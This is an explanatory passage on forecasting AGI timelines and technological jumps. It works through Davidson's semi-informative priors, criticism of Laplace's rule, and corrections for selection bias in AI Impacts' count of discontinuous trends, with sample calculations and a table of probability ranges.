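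To choose a first-trial probability for AGI, Davidson used four reference classes. He considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build to be the most informative. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he allowed for their all being successes, and his conservative estimate was 1/300. Developments that transformed work and society gave an upper limit of 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, and he had the best data for them but thought them the least relevant. He used the fourth class to check that the method did not predict an implausible number of transformative technologies, and it gave a conservative upper limit of 1/100.

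He combined these without a formula and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. That gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. When he also considered trials based on the amount of research and computing, he arrived at 8%, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. These percentages estimate the chance that AGI arrives, not the chance of a jump.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Davidson's model with diagrams. In the discussion of that article, one commenter called the prior "useless" because a research effort has no clear first trial whose probability we could use to estimate all the others. Davidson had already accepted that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but he argued that the choice of inputs mattered much more than the shape of the model. When he tried models in which researchers must complete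 several steps in order, the probabilities were much lower at first but came within a factor of two of his original results after a few decades.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the prior should place AGI sooner. More people care about when AI will arrive as it gets closer, so a person who asks the question is more likely to be living close to its arrival. This argument is weaker for jumps, because people also take an interest in technologies that never jump.

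There has been less disagreement about what is wrong with Laplace's rule. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* repeats that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends using reference classes or common sense to choose a lower starting probability. Sempere (2023) proposed testing the rule by counting how many of a set of open mathematical conjectures had been resolved after three, five and ten years. He would become more sceptical of the rule if the number fell outside its 99% interval. One possible fix is to add virtual observations, as Davidson does. Sempere also suggested asking experts for semi-informative priors about events that will be decided within a few years, which would test the method on questions where forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

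### Carrying unknown selection into the answer

Davidson's method suggests several ways to handle AI Impacts' unknown selection of trends. One is to calculate with several possible strengths of selection instead of guessing one. If trends with a jump were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the count as others, the 32% corresponds to a true share of 19%, 9% or 4%. A forecaster who considers the three values equally likely should use the average share, about 11%. This is higher than the 9% from the middle value alone, because changing the factor from 5 to 2 raises the share by more than changing it from 5 to 10 lowers it.

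A second possibility is to mix reference classes. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that a new technology resembles Sempere's sample, in which 8% make a large robust jump. The forecaster gives the other 10% to a small class of technologies that rest on newly discovered physics, and guesses that half of those jump. The mixture gives

> 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 12%

so even a small weight on a jumpy class makes a noticeable difference.

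The weights should change as evidence comes in. Davidson lowered the weight of those of his models that had given AGI a higher chance of arriving before 2020. In the example above, suppose all the jumps in the physics class happen within 50 years, and 5% of ordinary technologies jump in that time. After 50 years without a jump, the weight on the physics class would fall from 10% to about 5.5%.

A forecaster can also deliberately give the count little weight. An 8% prior with one virtual success is worth about 12 observed cases. If the forecaster then finds 20 closely related technologies, six of which jumped, the estimate rises to

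> (1 + 6) ÷ (12.5 + 20) ≈ 22%

With ten virtual successes, the same evidence would raise the estimate only to 11%. When nobody knows how strongly researchers selected the original cases, the weaker prior is more sensible, since a few well-chosen cases can correct it. But it offers less protection against selection in the new cases. If the forecaster found the 20 related technologies by searching for jumps, the 22% estimate would have AI Impacts' selection problem on a smaller scale.

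### From 12 in 38 to a range

The calculation below begins with AI Impacts' count and ends with probabilities for a new trend. It assumes that the team recognised every trend with a jump, and that each trend has about 100 years of usable records:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trends with a large robust jump, allowing for chance | 16% | 32% | 53% |
| How many times as likely a trend with a jump was to enter the count | 10 | 5 | 2 |
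| Share after correcting for selection | 2% | 9% | 36% |
| Chance of a jump in the next ten years | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Chance of passing a given level inside a jump | 0.7% | 3% | 14% |

The ten-year figures spread the corrected share evenly over the 100 years. The last row multiplies the corrected share by 38%, the portion of progress that comes from large robust jumps in trends that have them.

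The outer columns combine an unlucky sample with an extreme value for selection, so they are more like limits than a 95% interval. Chance and selection contribute about equally to the spread. Raising only the observed share from 16% to 53% raises the corrected share from 4% to 18%, and lowering only the selection factor from 10 to 2 raises it from 4% to 19%. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty from chance, but only a record of how the trends entered the count, or a sample chosen without regard to jumps, would reduce the uncertainty from selection.
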